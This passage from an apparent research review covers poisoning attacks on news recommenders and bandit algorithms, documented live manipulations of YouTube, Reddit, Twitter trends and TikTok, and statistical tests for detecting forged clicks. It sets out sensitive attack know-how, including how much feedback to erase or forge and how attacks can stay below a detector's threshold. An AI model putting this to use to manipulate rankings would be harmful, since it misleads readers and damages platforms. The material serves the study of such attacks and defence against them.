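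The logs also omit editors' decisions. At Yahoo, for example, unlogged orders to show a story at a given hour shifted live click rates away from the replayed ones. The shift was nearly the same for the two simpler models that Li and colleagues ran, but differed by about 11% between the simplest model and the one that learned about individual readers. An attack would get less exposure on the live site than in the log whenever editors reserved the slot.

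Ma and colleagues' attacker knows every reward, the algorithm and its settings, and can test 10,000 versions of the attack before choosing one. A real intruder might have an old copy of the log or be wrong about the size of the bonus. The Yahoo test doesn't measure how much such mistakes would matter.

### Attacks on ranked lists

Many news pages show a ranked list instead of a single story, as the modules on the New York Times home page do. Algorithms for online learning to rank choose and order several articles, then learn from the clicks. To learn from clicks, they need an assumption about how people read the list. In the cascade model, a reader goes down the list, clicks on the first appealing story and stops. In the position-based model, a reader can click on several stories, and the chance that they look at a slot depends only on its position.

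Forging clicks is harder under the cascade model, which allows at most one click per visit, so a second would expose the forgery. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* that erasing a click also makes the learner treat the stories below it, possibly including the target, as seen and rejected.

The attacker also has to choose the items that fill the rest of the list. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pick items at random to accompany the target, leave clicks on the target and these items alone, and erase clicks on everything else. They tested this under the position-based model with 100 films and lists of ten. An attack that left only the target's clicks alone failed, even though the number of clicks it changed grew in proportion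 to the number of rounds. Their method promoted the target about as well as a cruder attack that erased every click outside the chosen ten, but changed 40% fewer clicks.

Zuo and colleagues also dealt with a problem that affects ordinary bandits. The attack by Jun and colleagues calculates how much to subtract from each reward, but an attacker can't subtract an amount like 0.3 or 1.7 from a click. Zuo and colleagues round this amount up if a valid change can push the rival's average low enough. If none can, they use an earlier, lower estimate of the target's click rate, which is easier to satisfy. They prove that this attack needs only about log T erased clicks against UCB.

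The guarantee is again weak at the click rates of news headlines, because the margin between the rival's average and the target's must be smaller than the target's click rate. With a margin of two percentage points, the proof still allows each rival more than 100,000 impressions in a million rounds.

They also describe an attack that doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm. It erases each click on a rival article with a probability equal to the gap between the rival's click rate and the promoted article's, divided by the rival's rate. To promote article B, with a click rate of 2%, over article A, at 4%, the attacker erases half of A's clicks at random. In practice the attacker erases more, to allow for errors in estimating the rates.

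### Attacks that stop early

Some ranking algorithms, such as BatchRank, make decisions that they never revisit. BatchRank sorts articles into groups and permanently places one group above another once the data seem clear. Wang and colleagues exploit this with an attack they call attack-then-quit. For a limited time, the attacker reports a click on the target article whenever it is in the list and none on any other article. They prove that 16 L ln T page views are enough against BatchRank, where L is the number of articles and T is the total number of page views. With 20 articles and a million page views, that is about 4,400. The target then stays at the top, however few readers click on it.

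Algorithms based on UCB keep rechecking their choices. Wang and colleagues tested three of them, and two simple attacks that stopped after 2,000 rounds failed against all three.

Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, adapted the attack by Xu and colleagues to UCB-based ranking. The attackers again report no clicks at first, then report clicks only on the items they want to promote, and then stop falsifying feedback. In a test with ten films, lists of three and 500,000 rounds, the attack lasted 11,265 rounds under the cascade model and 12,811 under the position-based model, less than 3% of the run in both cases.

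The no-click phase again lengthens with the inverse square of the lowest click rate among the promoted items, which was a little over 8% in this test. If that rate were 2%, the formula for the cascade model would give a total of about 167,000 rounds, a third of the run.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that groups of ordinary people could use the method to promote worthwhile content that draws few clicks. But these groups, like Xu and colleagues' attackers, would have to control every click report until the attack ended, so on a news site they would have to be the only visitors during that time.

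Wang and colleagues also adapt Liu and Lai's attack to lists. In this attack, readers see a different article from the one the algorithm picked. Malware in the reader's browser could make the swap. The attacker must first add a set of unappealing articles to the pool, which is hard where editors choose the stories.

### A simulator that keeps running

These three ranking papers use film ratings from MovieLens instead of a click log. They turn the ratings into click probabilities, for example by counting any film rated above three stars as a click. People chose which films to rate, so the data don't suit replay evaluation and researchers have to simulate the responses.

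*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates more of the feedback loop. It starts from public data on news (MIND), films (MovieLens) and music (LastFM), and adds items for a coordinated group of accounts to promote. At each of 30 steps, the group interacts with its items, the ranking updates, and simulated readers respond to what they see. Each run is paired with one that has the same readers and items but no attack. The main measure compares the share of ordinary readers' recommendation slots that the promoted items fill in the two runs.

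With random recommendations, the attack gained almost nothing. When the ranking used popularity or a mixture of signals including past clicks, promoted items gained slots on all three datasets, including 14 to 16 percentage points on MovieLens and 39 to 47 on LastFM. The group made 1,120 forged interactions in these runs. A less coordinated group that made 552 gained less, but the groups differed in size and timing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coordination from that of volume.

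Li, Shao and Lyu also tested a model that recommends films by linking users with similar tastes. Fake accounts that interacted only with the target film had almost no effect at any volume. Fake accounts that also interacted with other films had no effect up to an injection ratio of 15%, but at 25% the target's share of the slots rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Fake accounts may need to resemble real users before they affect what the model recommends to others.

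The simulator has no bandit that explores uncertain articles, and its readers follow a formula that the researchers didn't fit to real clicks. The gains therefore can't predict what would happen on a news site. They show that forged interactions can keep spreading when the ranking and the readers influence each other, a feedback loop that the Yahoo test leaves out.

The table compares the data in these studies with those in two attack papers from earlier sections.

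| Study | Data | Scale | Readers' responses | Does the model keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Yahoo front-page log | 20 articles, 8,000 training visits | Real clicks | No |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Jester jokes, MovieLens films | 1 million rounds | Simulated from ratings | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues (2025) | MovieLens films | 10 films, 1 million rounds | Simulated from ratings | Yes |
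| Zuo and colleagues | MovieLens films | 100 films, lists of 10, 100,000 rounds | Simulated from ratings | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | MovieLens films | 50 films, lists of 5 | Simulated from ratings | Yes |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | MovieLens films | 10 films, lists of 3, 500,000 rounds | Simulated from ratings | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, CoSimRec | MIND news, MovieLens films, LastFM music | 1,000 items, 200 simulated accounts, 30 steps | Simulated from a fixed formula | Yes |

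## Attacks on live recommenders

Several research teams in the 2010s forged feedback on running sites to learn what stored logs can't show. People trying to sell products or win elections have also left traces of their own attempts. Most of the targeted systems ranked items by counting visits, votes or posts, and none was publicly known to use a bandit algorithm. The evidence is therefore more relevant to whether forged feedback can move a live ranking at all than to the theorems about UCB or Thompson sampling.

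### False histories at YouTube, Google and Amazon

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) altered the personal histories that sites use to choose what each visitor sees. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site without the visitor's knowledge. If the visitor is logged in to YouTube, for example, YouTube may add a video they never watched to their history. As with malware, the false records come from a genuine account, but the attacker doesn't have to infect the device. Only that visitor's recommendations change, so an attacker who wants a large audience needs many people to open the page.

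When Xing and colleagues tested their attack, YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video and based at most two of them on the viewer's history. They tried to promote 100 popular channels, each on a new account, and then opened 114 videos. Both personalized suggestions came from the promoted channel every time. The attack was less reliable on accounts with a real history, where 14 of 22 volunteers saw a promoted video beside all three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories seemed to give more protection, although the attack still worked nearly 80% of the time on one account with almost 3,500 earlier views.

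Xing and colleagues attacked both ways Google adjusted its search results to a user, one based on the last few searches and the other on the user's whole search history.

| | Recent searches | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| False searches added | 1 to 3 | 25 |
| Pages already among the top ten results that moved up | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Pages that moved from the second or third screen to the first | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |
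| How long it lasted | Four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first | After 60 more searches, 72% of a sample of 100 were still higher |

The right-hand column overstates how well the attack would work in practice, because the researchers tried up to 25 different sets of search terms for each page and kept the best, whereas a real attacker would usually get one attempt. The left-hand column covers only pages whose owners had listed distinctive keywords. Of the attacks that had already succeeded, 97% of those on recent searches and 78% of those on the whole history also worked on ten volunteers' accounts.

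On Amazon, the researchers placed best-selling products on a new visitor's home page about 78% of the time on average, but only 5% for gift cards, a product Amazon sells itself. Obscure products were harder to promote. Amazon based its recommendations only on the latest products viewed and the latest search, so the effect would have faded as soon as the visitor looked at something else.

Xing and colleagues report that the three companies did not reply. They explain that a site could stop this attack by accepting only requests that carry a token it had issued, but it would then lose the data it legitimately collects from other sites. The attack's success rates apply to the companies' 2013 designs and can't be assumed to hold for their current products.

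### Fake visits at five large sites

Four years later, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists that every visitor sees, such as "People who viewed this also viewed". These lists depend on co-visits, meaning that someone opened both items in one session. YouTube had published its measure of how closely two videos are related:

similarity = co-visits of the pair / (views of the first × views of the second)

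Suppose the last video on X's list has 5,000 views and 200 co-visits with X. A video with no co-visits with X needs 21 fake ones to overtake it if it has 500 views, and about 2,100 if it has 50,000. As with article B and its 2,000 impressions, a score based on little data is easier to change. YouTube partly guarded against this by leaving very unpopular videos off its lists.

Yang and colleagues chose 40 items on each of five sites, 20 to promote and 20 to demote, and sent fake co-visits for three weeks. On YouTube they limited themselves to about 2,400 every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in all. By the end, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and more than half of the targeted lists had changed as intended. The videos with those lists had over 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, so the figure doesn't show how many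 people saw the promoted video.

Attacks on the other sites had smaller effects. On Yelp, each promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, each promoted person gained about 15 places on other people's lists. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous visits, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded there. Once a product sold more than a few copies, Amazon replaced its "also viewed" list with one based on purchases, so the attackers couldn't manipulate some lists.

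Demoting an item took more forged clicks than promoting one, because the researchers had to push several other items up a list until the target fell off it. A video can also drop off a list without an attack, so the demotion figures are weaker evidence than the promotion figures.

On all the sites, the lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake visits. Yang and colleagues adjusted their targets every 12 hours, so they were usually working from results a day or two old. They recorded the lists during the attack but gave no figures for how long the changes lasted afterward. They also reported the attacks to the sites. By then Google's researchers had described a newer YouTube recommender based on deep learning, and Yang and colleagues didn't know whether their method would work on it.

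### Votes on news aggregators

Users of a news aggregator submit links and vote on them. Unlike clicks, votes produce a score that other readers can see, so a forged vote may influence those readers as well as the ranking.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured how existing ratings influence later votes, with the help of a site they couldn't name for legal reasons. According to MIT News (2013), they randomly altered ratings in a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments. Comments whose ratings they had raised were 32% more likely to get a favourable vote from the next reader and ended with average ratings 25% higher. Comments whose ratings they had lowered drew more negative votes, but positive votes from other readers more than offset them. The gain from raised ratings appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT,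 general news or humorous stories.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program took the newest post every two minutes and randomly gave it one up-vote, one down-vote or nothing. It cast the vote immediately or up to an hour later. They read the scores four days afterwards and subtracted their own votes. A separate program did the same for comments. The table gives the average change compared with untouched items.

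| | Number in the experiment | One up-vote | One down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Comments | 96,486 | No reliable change | −37.4% |

A few posts with very high scores dominate averages like these, so Glenski and Weninger also used tests based on the rank order of the scores, which still showed the effect on posts. They periodically checked that Reddit hadn't blocked their accounts or ignored their votes, and concluded that it had counted all the votes.

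The results for comments contradict those of Muchnik and colleagues, whose readers offset the negative votes. Glenski and Weninger say the site in that study ordered comments by time alone. Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment that loses a vote there may sink before anyone sees it and corrects the score. This would be the live counterpart of article A's lost clicks. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two sites may simply have had different readers.

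Researchers from Thinkst, a security consulting firm, also forged votes on Reddit, but with less care. VICE reported that they apologised to Reddit's users for a study with fake accounts that they had failed to report to the moderators. They easily got posts onto the front page of a forum with about 130,000 subscribers, where moderators identified only 20 of their 50 accounts. On a news forum with more than six million subscribers, they had trouble promoting posts but could still push one down from 70 points to 30. This difference fits the earlier estimate that manipulating a busier site takes more forged visits.

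The public relations firm Hack PR also described buying up-votes for a news story until it became the most popular article on Reddit's politics forum. In its account, published by The Next Web (2017), more than 50 media outlets covered the story within days. The firm had a reason to exaggerate. It was also sending the link to more than 20,000 journalists, so the coverage can't be attributed to the votes alone.

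### Fake trends in Turkey

The best-documented manipulation by real attackers targeted Twitter's list of trends, the words and hashtags popular at the moment. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade in fake trends in Turkey. The sellers used bots and real people's hijacked accounts to post a phrase many times within a few minutes, and soon deleted the posts. Twitter refreshed the list every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed.

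Elmas and colleagues recognised these posts by their wording, which strung together unrelated dictionary words. In a 1% sample of all tweets from June 2015 to September 2019, they found 32,895 attacked trends involving about 108,000 accounts. They counted an attack only if the sample held at least four such posts, so each attack had roughly 400 or more in total. During the summer of 2019 they also recorded the list of trends every five minutes. On an average day, attacks accounted for 27% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top ten, 47% of those in its top five and 20% of those in the worldwide top ten.

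Among attacks that large, about 95% of the hashtags reached the list. The real success rate is probably lower, because the method would have missed smaller failures. Most of the phrases reached the list within about five minutes of the posts, compared with about an hour for ordinary trends. Half of them stayed for at least 105 minutes after first entering, compared with 60 minutes for other trends that had reached the top ten.

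A phrase's staying on the list doesn't prove that the forged posts had a lasting effect of their own. In 71% of 1,650 cases, the sellers had deleted every post before the phrase appeared. Afterwards, some phrases drew real discussion, such as a slogan against Syrian refugees, others needed another round of fake posts, and an advertisement for a café got attention only from the bots.

The researchers notified Twitter in July 2019, when it acknowledged the attacks, and again in June 2020, when it promised to pass the report on, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. A follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes the same pattern of bulk posting and quick deletion, with sellers using the same accounts for many attacks. These figures describe Twitter's system before the company became X. That system ranked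 phrases by recent popularity and didn't need to explore, because it could count every post whether or not the phrase was on the trends list.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. Romanian intelligence documents declassified that month alleged a coordinated campaign on TikTok. VSquare, an investigative news site, reports that they mention paid influencers and more than 25,000 accounts. VIGINUM (2025), the French service that monitors foreign digital interference, also concluded that a sophisticated campaign had manipulated TikTok's algorithm.

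TikTok's own disclosures confirm part of this. According to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, the company first announced that it had removed 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, with 1,781 followers between them, a much smaller operation than the authorities had described. TikTok later reported a number closer to the authorities'. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the company found 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried in December 2024 to promote Georgescu and a political party by posting comments on a large scale.

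There is a separate dispute over who paid for the campaign. Dima (2026) writes in *Comisia Europeană* that, according to a preliminary report by a US House committee, TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign. This lack of evidence would not rule out a campaign by someone else, and it doesn't conflict with the removal of fake accounts.

The effect on recommendations is harder to establish than the presence of fake accounts. Influencers promoted Georgescu to real followers, and many viewers watched because they were interested, so the number of fake accounts isn't enough to work out how much of the exposure came from forged activity. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* (2026) reports that the case centres partly on TikTok's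 recommender systems, including the risk of coordinated or automated manipulation. The case was still open after almost two years, with a possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Until the Commission publishes findings, the Romanian case is good evidence that someone forged engagement on a large scale but weak evidence of how much it changed people's feeds. It is also unclear from public sources whether the part of TikTok involved is a bandit.

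### When a platform boosts its own videos

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) measured how a temporary push affects later recommendations, which the Romanian evidence does not show. Their experiment involved no forgery. A large short-video platform wanted its users to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users, which let the researchers compare them with everyone else.

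Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. They conclude that the system learned from these users' behaviour during the campaign that they liked such videos, and kept showing them more afterwards.

They call the earlier state an "inaction zone". A system that rarely shows a kind of video learns little about it, and so has no basis for showing more of it. The greedy rule that never returns to article A gets stuck in much the same way, and the experiment suggests that a large platform can too. They infer the mechanism from changes in feeds and behaviour, and other explanations fit the result less well.

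The lasting effect depended on honest feedback, though. Viewers kept watching the new videos, so the data that came in after the boost confirmed what the system had learned. The same feedback works against an attacker who promotes a story that readers don't want, as with article B. The experiment is therefore better evidence for lasting effects when an attacker gives an underrated item a start, or hides a good one, than when the attacker promotes a poor one.

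### Which parts of the theory hold up

| Case | What went in | Effect on the ranking | Did it outlast the input? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Google and Amazon histories (2013) | False views and searches on one account | Clear, for that account only | On Google, from ten minutes to more than 60 searches | Controlled tests, mostly on new accounts |
| "Also viewed" lists on five sites (2017) | Thousands of fake co-visits a day | Clear | Not measured | Before-and-after tests |
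| Unnamed news aggregator (2013) | Altered ratings on comments | Higher ratings; comments not ordered by score | Yes | Large randomised experiment |
| Reddit (2013–14) | One vote per item | Posts up or down, comments down | Yes, after four days | Large randomised experiment |
| Twitter trends in Turkey (2015–19) | Hundreds of posts per phrase | Clear | Often, for an hour or two | Observation of thousands of attacks |
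| TikTok in Romania (2024) | Fake comments, according to TikTok | Alleged | Unknown | Official reports; investigation open |
| Short-video platform (2026) | The operator's own boost | Clear | Yes, for weeks | Randomised experiment, no forgery |

These cases leave little doubt that forged feedback can change what people see on a live system. They also match the calculations of where this is easiest. New YouTube accounts, unpopular videos and minutes-old Reddit posts all had short records and were easy to influence. Promoting an item was easier than demoting a rival wherever attackers had to outweigh a long record, as on YouTube's lists.

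No live attack came near the control that attackers have in the theorems and had in simulations. The most successful live test, on new YouTube accounts, gained two of 20 to 40 suggestions. No live attacker showed that a number of forgeries growing only with log T could hold a position. The Turkish sellers sometimes attacked the same phrase again to hold its position.

The live attackers also lacked the current figures on each rival item that the theorems assume they have. Yang and colleagues saw only the finished recommendation lists, a day or two late, and had to estimate the rest. Their success rate fell where the site didn't publish view counts. This supports the guess that an outsider would do much worse than the simulated attackers, but it doesn't show how much worse on a news site.

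### Why researchers seldom test live sites

A live test changes what people see and can harm people and businesses. On Yelp, Yang and colleagues tried to push 20 real restaurants off recommendation lists. On LinkedIn, the recommended items were people. The researchers argued that no known method could give the same results without attacking the real systems. They kept the attacks small and confirmed that their study was exempt from ethics review. Glenski and Weninger's programs cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit, and anyone who wrote or read there could become part of the experiment without knowing it.

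Testing attacks on live recommenders is riskier for news than for other content, because a test could bury a true and urgent story or promote a false one. Even observing an attack from inside can mean taking part in it. Elmas and colleagues let the Turkish sellers take over an account made to study how they worked, and it sent 563 tweets for them in six months.

Researchers who test attacks on a live site with fake accounts and automated visits usually breach its terms of service and, depending on the country and the method, may also break computer misuse laws. Getting the company's permission solves both problems, but the researchers then depend on its goodwill and may have to hide its name, as Muchnik and colleagues did. Companies have little to gain from publishing an experiment that shows how to cheat them.

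Many researchers therefore change only the feeds of accounts they control. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), automated accounts posed as fans of gaming, food or both and each watched about 500 videos a day to show how the feed adapted. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a program that likes selected videos to steer an account's feed towards a topic or a mood, such as sadness. Such audits measure how strongly a recommender responds to one user's behaviour, but not whether a thousand such users could change everyone else's feeds, which is what an attacker on a news site wants.

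Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports poor reproducibility and only short-term validity of findings. The results of the 2013 and 2017 attacks may be out of date too.

### The missing test on a known bandit

Forged clicks don't appear in the published accounts of the bandits at MSN and the New York Times. Attackers may prefer platforms where anyone can post, because editors choose what enters a news site's pool of articles. Filters may also catch most attempts. Or attacks may go unnoticed, or be noticed but not published, since a site that finds false clicks has no duty to tell the public and some reason not to. An outsider who manipulates a feed also usually can't tell what algorithm is behind it, so an attack on a bandit could be reported only as an attack on a feed.

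The lack of reported attacks is therefore poor evidence either that bandits are safe or that attackers have found a way in. A site's operator is best placed to find out. It could give a small random group of readers their own copy of the model, add labelled fake clicks to that copy's training data, and measure how long the change lasted. If the groups shared a model, the fake clicks would also alter the comparison group's pages.

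The harm depends on which story the operator promotes. Promoting a story with a 2% click rate over one with 4% would lose 2,000 clicks in 100,000 impressions. If the rates were 3.8% and 4%, the loss would be 200 clicks, and readers would hardly notice. The operator could discard the copy afterwards. The test would bypass the site's filters, since the operator would add the clicks itself, but it would use real readers instead of the simulated ones in the attack papers.

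## Detection from the rewards themselves

Only a site's operator has the full record of impressions and clicks. The simplest way to use it is to check whether each article's clicks still look honest, without identifying who sent them. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes such a check, a statistical homogeneity test of whether all the rewards of one arm could have come from the same distribution. The idea comes from work on rainfall records.

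### An interval after every impression

After each impression, the operator calculates an interval around the article's average reward so far:

average after n impressions ± β(n), where β(n) = √( (2σ² / n) ln(π² K n² / 3δ) )

This is the margin of error from Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, but δ is now the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The interval is very wide at first and narrows as impressions accumulate.

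If all the rewards come from one distribution, the article's true average should lie inside every interval, so the intervals should share at least one point. To check this, the operator needs to store only two numbers per article, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end so far, and raises an alarm when the first exceeds the second.

The chance that even one honest average leaves this margin during the run and triggers a false alarm is at most δ. A site that restarts the test each day with δ = 0.05 should get a false alarm at most about once every 20 days, as long as readers' true click rates stay constant.

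### Why the known attacks set it off

Jun and colleagues' attack leaves a rival arm's first reward alone and then lowers its average below the target's. With ten arms and σ = 0.1, β(1) is 0.36, so if the rival's first reward is 1, its first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36. After 20 rewards, β has shrunk to 0.11, and an average below about 0.53 sets off the alarm. If the target's average is 0.3, the attacker can't push the rival's average below it without setting off the alarm.

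Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the first arm the algorithm tries. If that arm's first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than β(1), an undetected attack on UCB1 almost always fails. Either the share of rounds in which the algorithm picks the target shrinks toward zero, or the total change the attacker must make to rewards grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. They prove a similar result for epsilon-greedy.

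They also simulated Jun and colleagues' attack with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms over 20,000 rounds. The rewards were Gaussian with a noise level of 0.1, and each experiment had 20 runs. The test detected the attack with high probability in both settings. When the attack targeted UCB1, the alarm usually came soon after the algorithm had tried every arm once. When it targeted epsilon-greedy, which in this setup picked arms at random for the first 500 rounds per arm, the alarm came at more varied times. The attacker changes the rewards less during that random period.

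### A change held constant from the first impression

The test compares an arm's rewards only with that arm's earlier rewards. If an attacker lowers every reward of an arm by the same amount, starting with the first, the rewards remain as homogeneous as honest ones. Wang and colleagues prove that such an attack sets off the alarm no more often than honest rewards do.

Their attack handles the first arm differently because it uses that arm's first reward to decide how far to push down the others. It leaves this reward unchanged, then lowers the arm's average as far as the test allows. The attack's success therefore depends on the first reward, which Wang and colleagues treat as outside anyone's control. In their simulations, the attack captured a share of rounds that didn't shrink over time when that reward was 0.8 times β(1) above the target's average, but failed when it was 1.2 times β(1)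 above.

The protection doesn't extend to every algorithm. Wang and colleagues construct a learner with ordinary regret of order log T that an attacker can almost always control without being noticed. The design is artificial, with certain exact reward values triggering special choices. For algorithms that choose at random, such as Thompson sampling, their general theorem doesn't establish whether the protection holds.

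The first reward gives a news site no protection. With σ at ½, ten articles and δ at 0.05, β(1) is 1.8. A click is worth 1, so a first reward can never exceed the target's average by that much. The attacker doesn't need a reference value either, because no reward can be lower than 0. Erasing all of article A's clicks from the start leaves a series of zeros, which is perfectly homogeneous.

Erasing half of A's clicks at random from the start also passes, since the result looks exactly like an honest article with a 2% click rate. So does malware that clicks on article B from a fixed 2% of readers' devices. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) reports another advantage of starting early. Attacks made entirely in the first rounds could do much more damage to most of the ranking algorithms than periodic attacks on the same number of rounds.

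### How long the test takes with clicks

Suppose instead that the attacker starts late, and A's recorded click rate drops from its genuine 4% to 2%. To separate the two rates, each interval has to shrink to about one percentage point on either side, which takes roughly 150,000 impressions.

The test needs more than that, because its later averages still include all the earlier clicks. If clicks arrive at exactly these rates, the test raises an alarm after about 630,000 impressions at the earliest, including the 150,000 before the change. In the Yahoo system that Agarwal and Chen helped to build, an article on trial got 22,000 to 38,000 impressions in its lifetime. Complex, with 35,000 events a day, would need 18 days to reach that total. At MSN's settings and 1,000 requests a second, the favoured article would reach 630,000 impressions in 15 minutes and any other article in about ten and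 a half hours.

A more drastic attack on the original example, in which the attacker erases every later click on A after its 10,000 honest impressions, would also go unnoticed. A's interval at that point runs from about 0.5% to 7.5%, so the alarm would go off only after another 900,000 impressions without a click. An attacker who promotes B needs about 42 fake clicks to bring it level with A, and could add over 300 at once without setting off the alarm.

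The test works better where positive responses are common. In the earlier film example from Zeng and colleagues, 692 fake dislikes lower the average of a film with 346 ratings from 60% to 20%. With σ at ½ and ten films, the two intervals allow a fall of about 26 points, so the test would detect this attack.

Changes spread evenly over a log are harder to spot, even when they are large. Ma and colleagues' attack on Yahoo's log raised the target's recorded click rate to nearly 24%, compared with about 3% for a typical article. A person comparing the articles would notice that at once, but a test that compares each article only with its own record might miss it.

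### Sharper tests for a change

Statisticians have better tools for finding the moment when a rate changes. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use a likelihood-ratio test designed for rewards between 0 and 1. It splits the article's record at every possible point s and calculates

s × kl(p₁, p) + (n − s) × kl(p₂, p)

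where p₁ is the click rate before the split, p₂ the rate after it and p the rate over all n impressions. The function kl measures how different two click rates are:

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The alarm goes off if the largest of these values exceeds a threshold. Besson and colleagues prove that, with one choice of threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. In practice they recommend a lower threshold, ln(n√n / δ), because simulations suggest that the proven one is too cautious. The table shows roughly how many impressions of A each method needs before and after a fall from 4% to 2%, with δ at 0.05.

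| Method | Impressions at 4% | Impressions at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity test | 150,000 | 480,000 |
| Likelihood ratio, assuming the widest possible scatter | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Likelihood ratio for clicks, proven threshold | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Likelihood ratio for clicks, recommended threshold | 4,800 | 4,800 |

The likelihood ratio is faster partly because it separates clicks before the change from those after it. The version for clicks is faster still because it accounts for rewards varying much less when 4% of readers click than when half do. At the recommended threshold, Yahoo's trial sample would take 60 to 80 minutes to supply the 4,800 impressions needed after the change, which is soon enough to be useful.

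These figures assume that the site keeps showing A, but a successful attack makes it stop doing so. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that UCB, after an initial period, tries every arm at least ln(t/2) times in t rounds, whatever the rewards are. In a million rounds, that guarantees each article only 13 impressions, too few for any test. Besson and colleagues make their algorithm show every article at regular intervals so that it can detect changes in articles it would otherwise ignore.

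Even then, detectors are hard to tune. Besson and colleagues tested three kinds on a simulated problem with three arms and four changes, each of at least 30 percentage points, over 100,000 rounds. Their own method raised about three alarms on average, and one that compares the two halves of a recent window raised about two. The third, which estimates an arm's average from its first few hundred rewards and watches for drift away from it, raised 5.8 alarms with one setting and 28.5 with another.

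### When honest click rates change

All these tests assume that an article's click rate stays the same unless someone interferes. This is rarely true on news sites. Breakfast readers differ from midnight readers. An article that moves from the third slot to the first gets more attention, and a lead article loses clicks when a bigger story appears beside it.

Articles also lose their appeal. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) distinguish content that loses clicks because it is outdated from content that loses them because the recommender has shown it so often that people are bored. Besson and colleagues describe a test by Seznec and colleagues on nine nights of Yahoo's front-page log from May 2009, chosen because click rates mostly fell between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. A version of Besson and colleagues' algorithm, which discards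 an article's old record after an alarm, consistently did best or close to it. The alarms were useful there because the algorithm used them to relearn an article's appeal, rather than as evidence of an attack.

An operator looking for attacks would find the same alarms a nuisance. If A's click rate fell from 4% to 3% for ordinary reasons, the likelihood-ratio test with the recommended threshold would need about 26,000 impressions at each rate to detect the drop. At 1,000 requests a second, MSN's favoured article gets that many in under 40 seconds. A sensitive test on a large site therefore reacts to small shifts unrelated to forgery, while a small site may have to wait hours or days for it to detect a real attack.

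A looser threshold finds a change sooner but makes false alarms more likely, as *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019) explains. An attacker who can estimate the threshold can also stay just below it. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) tests a learner on five changes sized to fall near the limit of what its detector can find. The learner either missed such changes or found them late, so its regret was noticeably higher.

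### Telling an attack from drift

Some forged streams are impossible to distinguish from honest ones. If an attacker erases half of an item's clicks at random, the log is the same as if readers had lost interest in it. The site should follow a real change in interest but ignore a false one.

Theorists distinguish real changes from tampering by the true rewards behind the log. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a learner for which the weights that predict rewards can change in every round, and an attacker can also alter the reward after seeing which arm the learner picked. It scores the learner on the true rewards, so following a false change counts as a loss. It also treats the two kinds of change separately, because tampering that depends on the chosen arm need not fit any single set of weights. This might help the operator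 of a model with shared weights detect tampering, since a real change in taste should affect similar articles together. But Wang, Xu and Wang's work on linear bandits showed that an attacker can often choose false rewards that fit a single set of weights.

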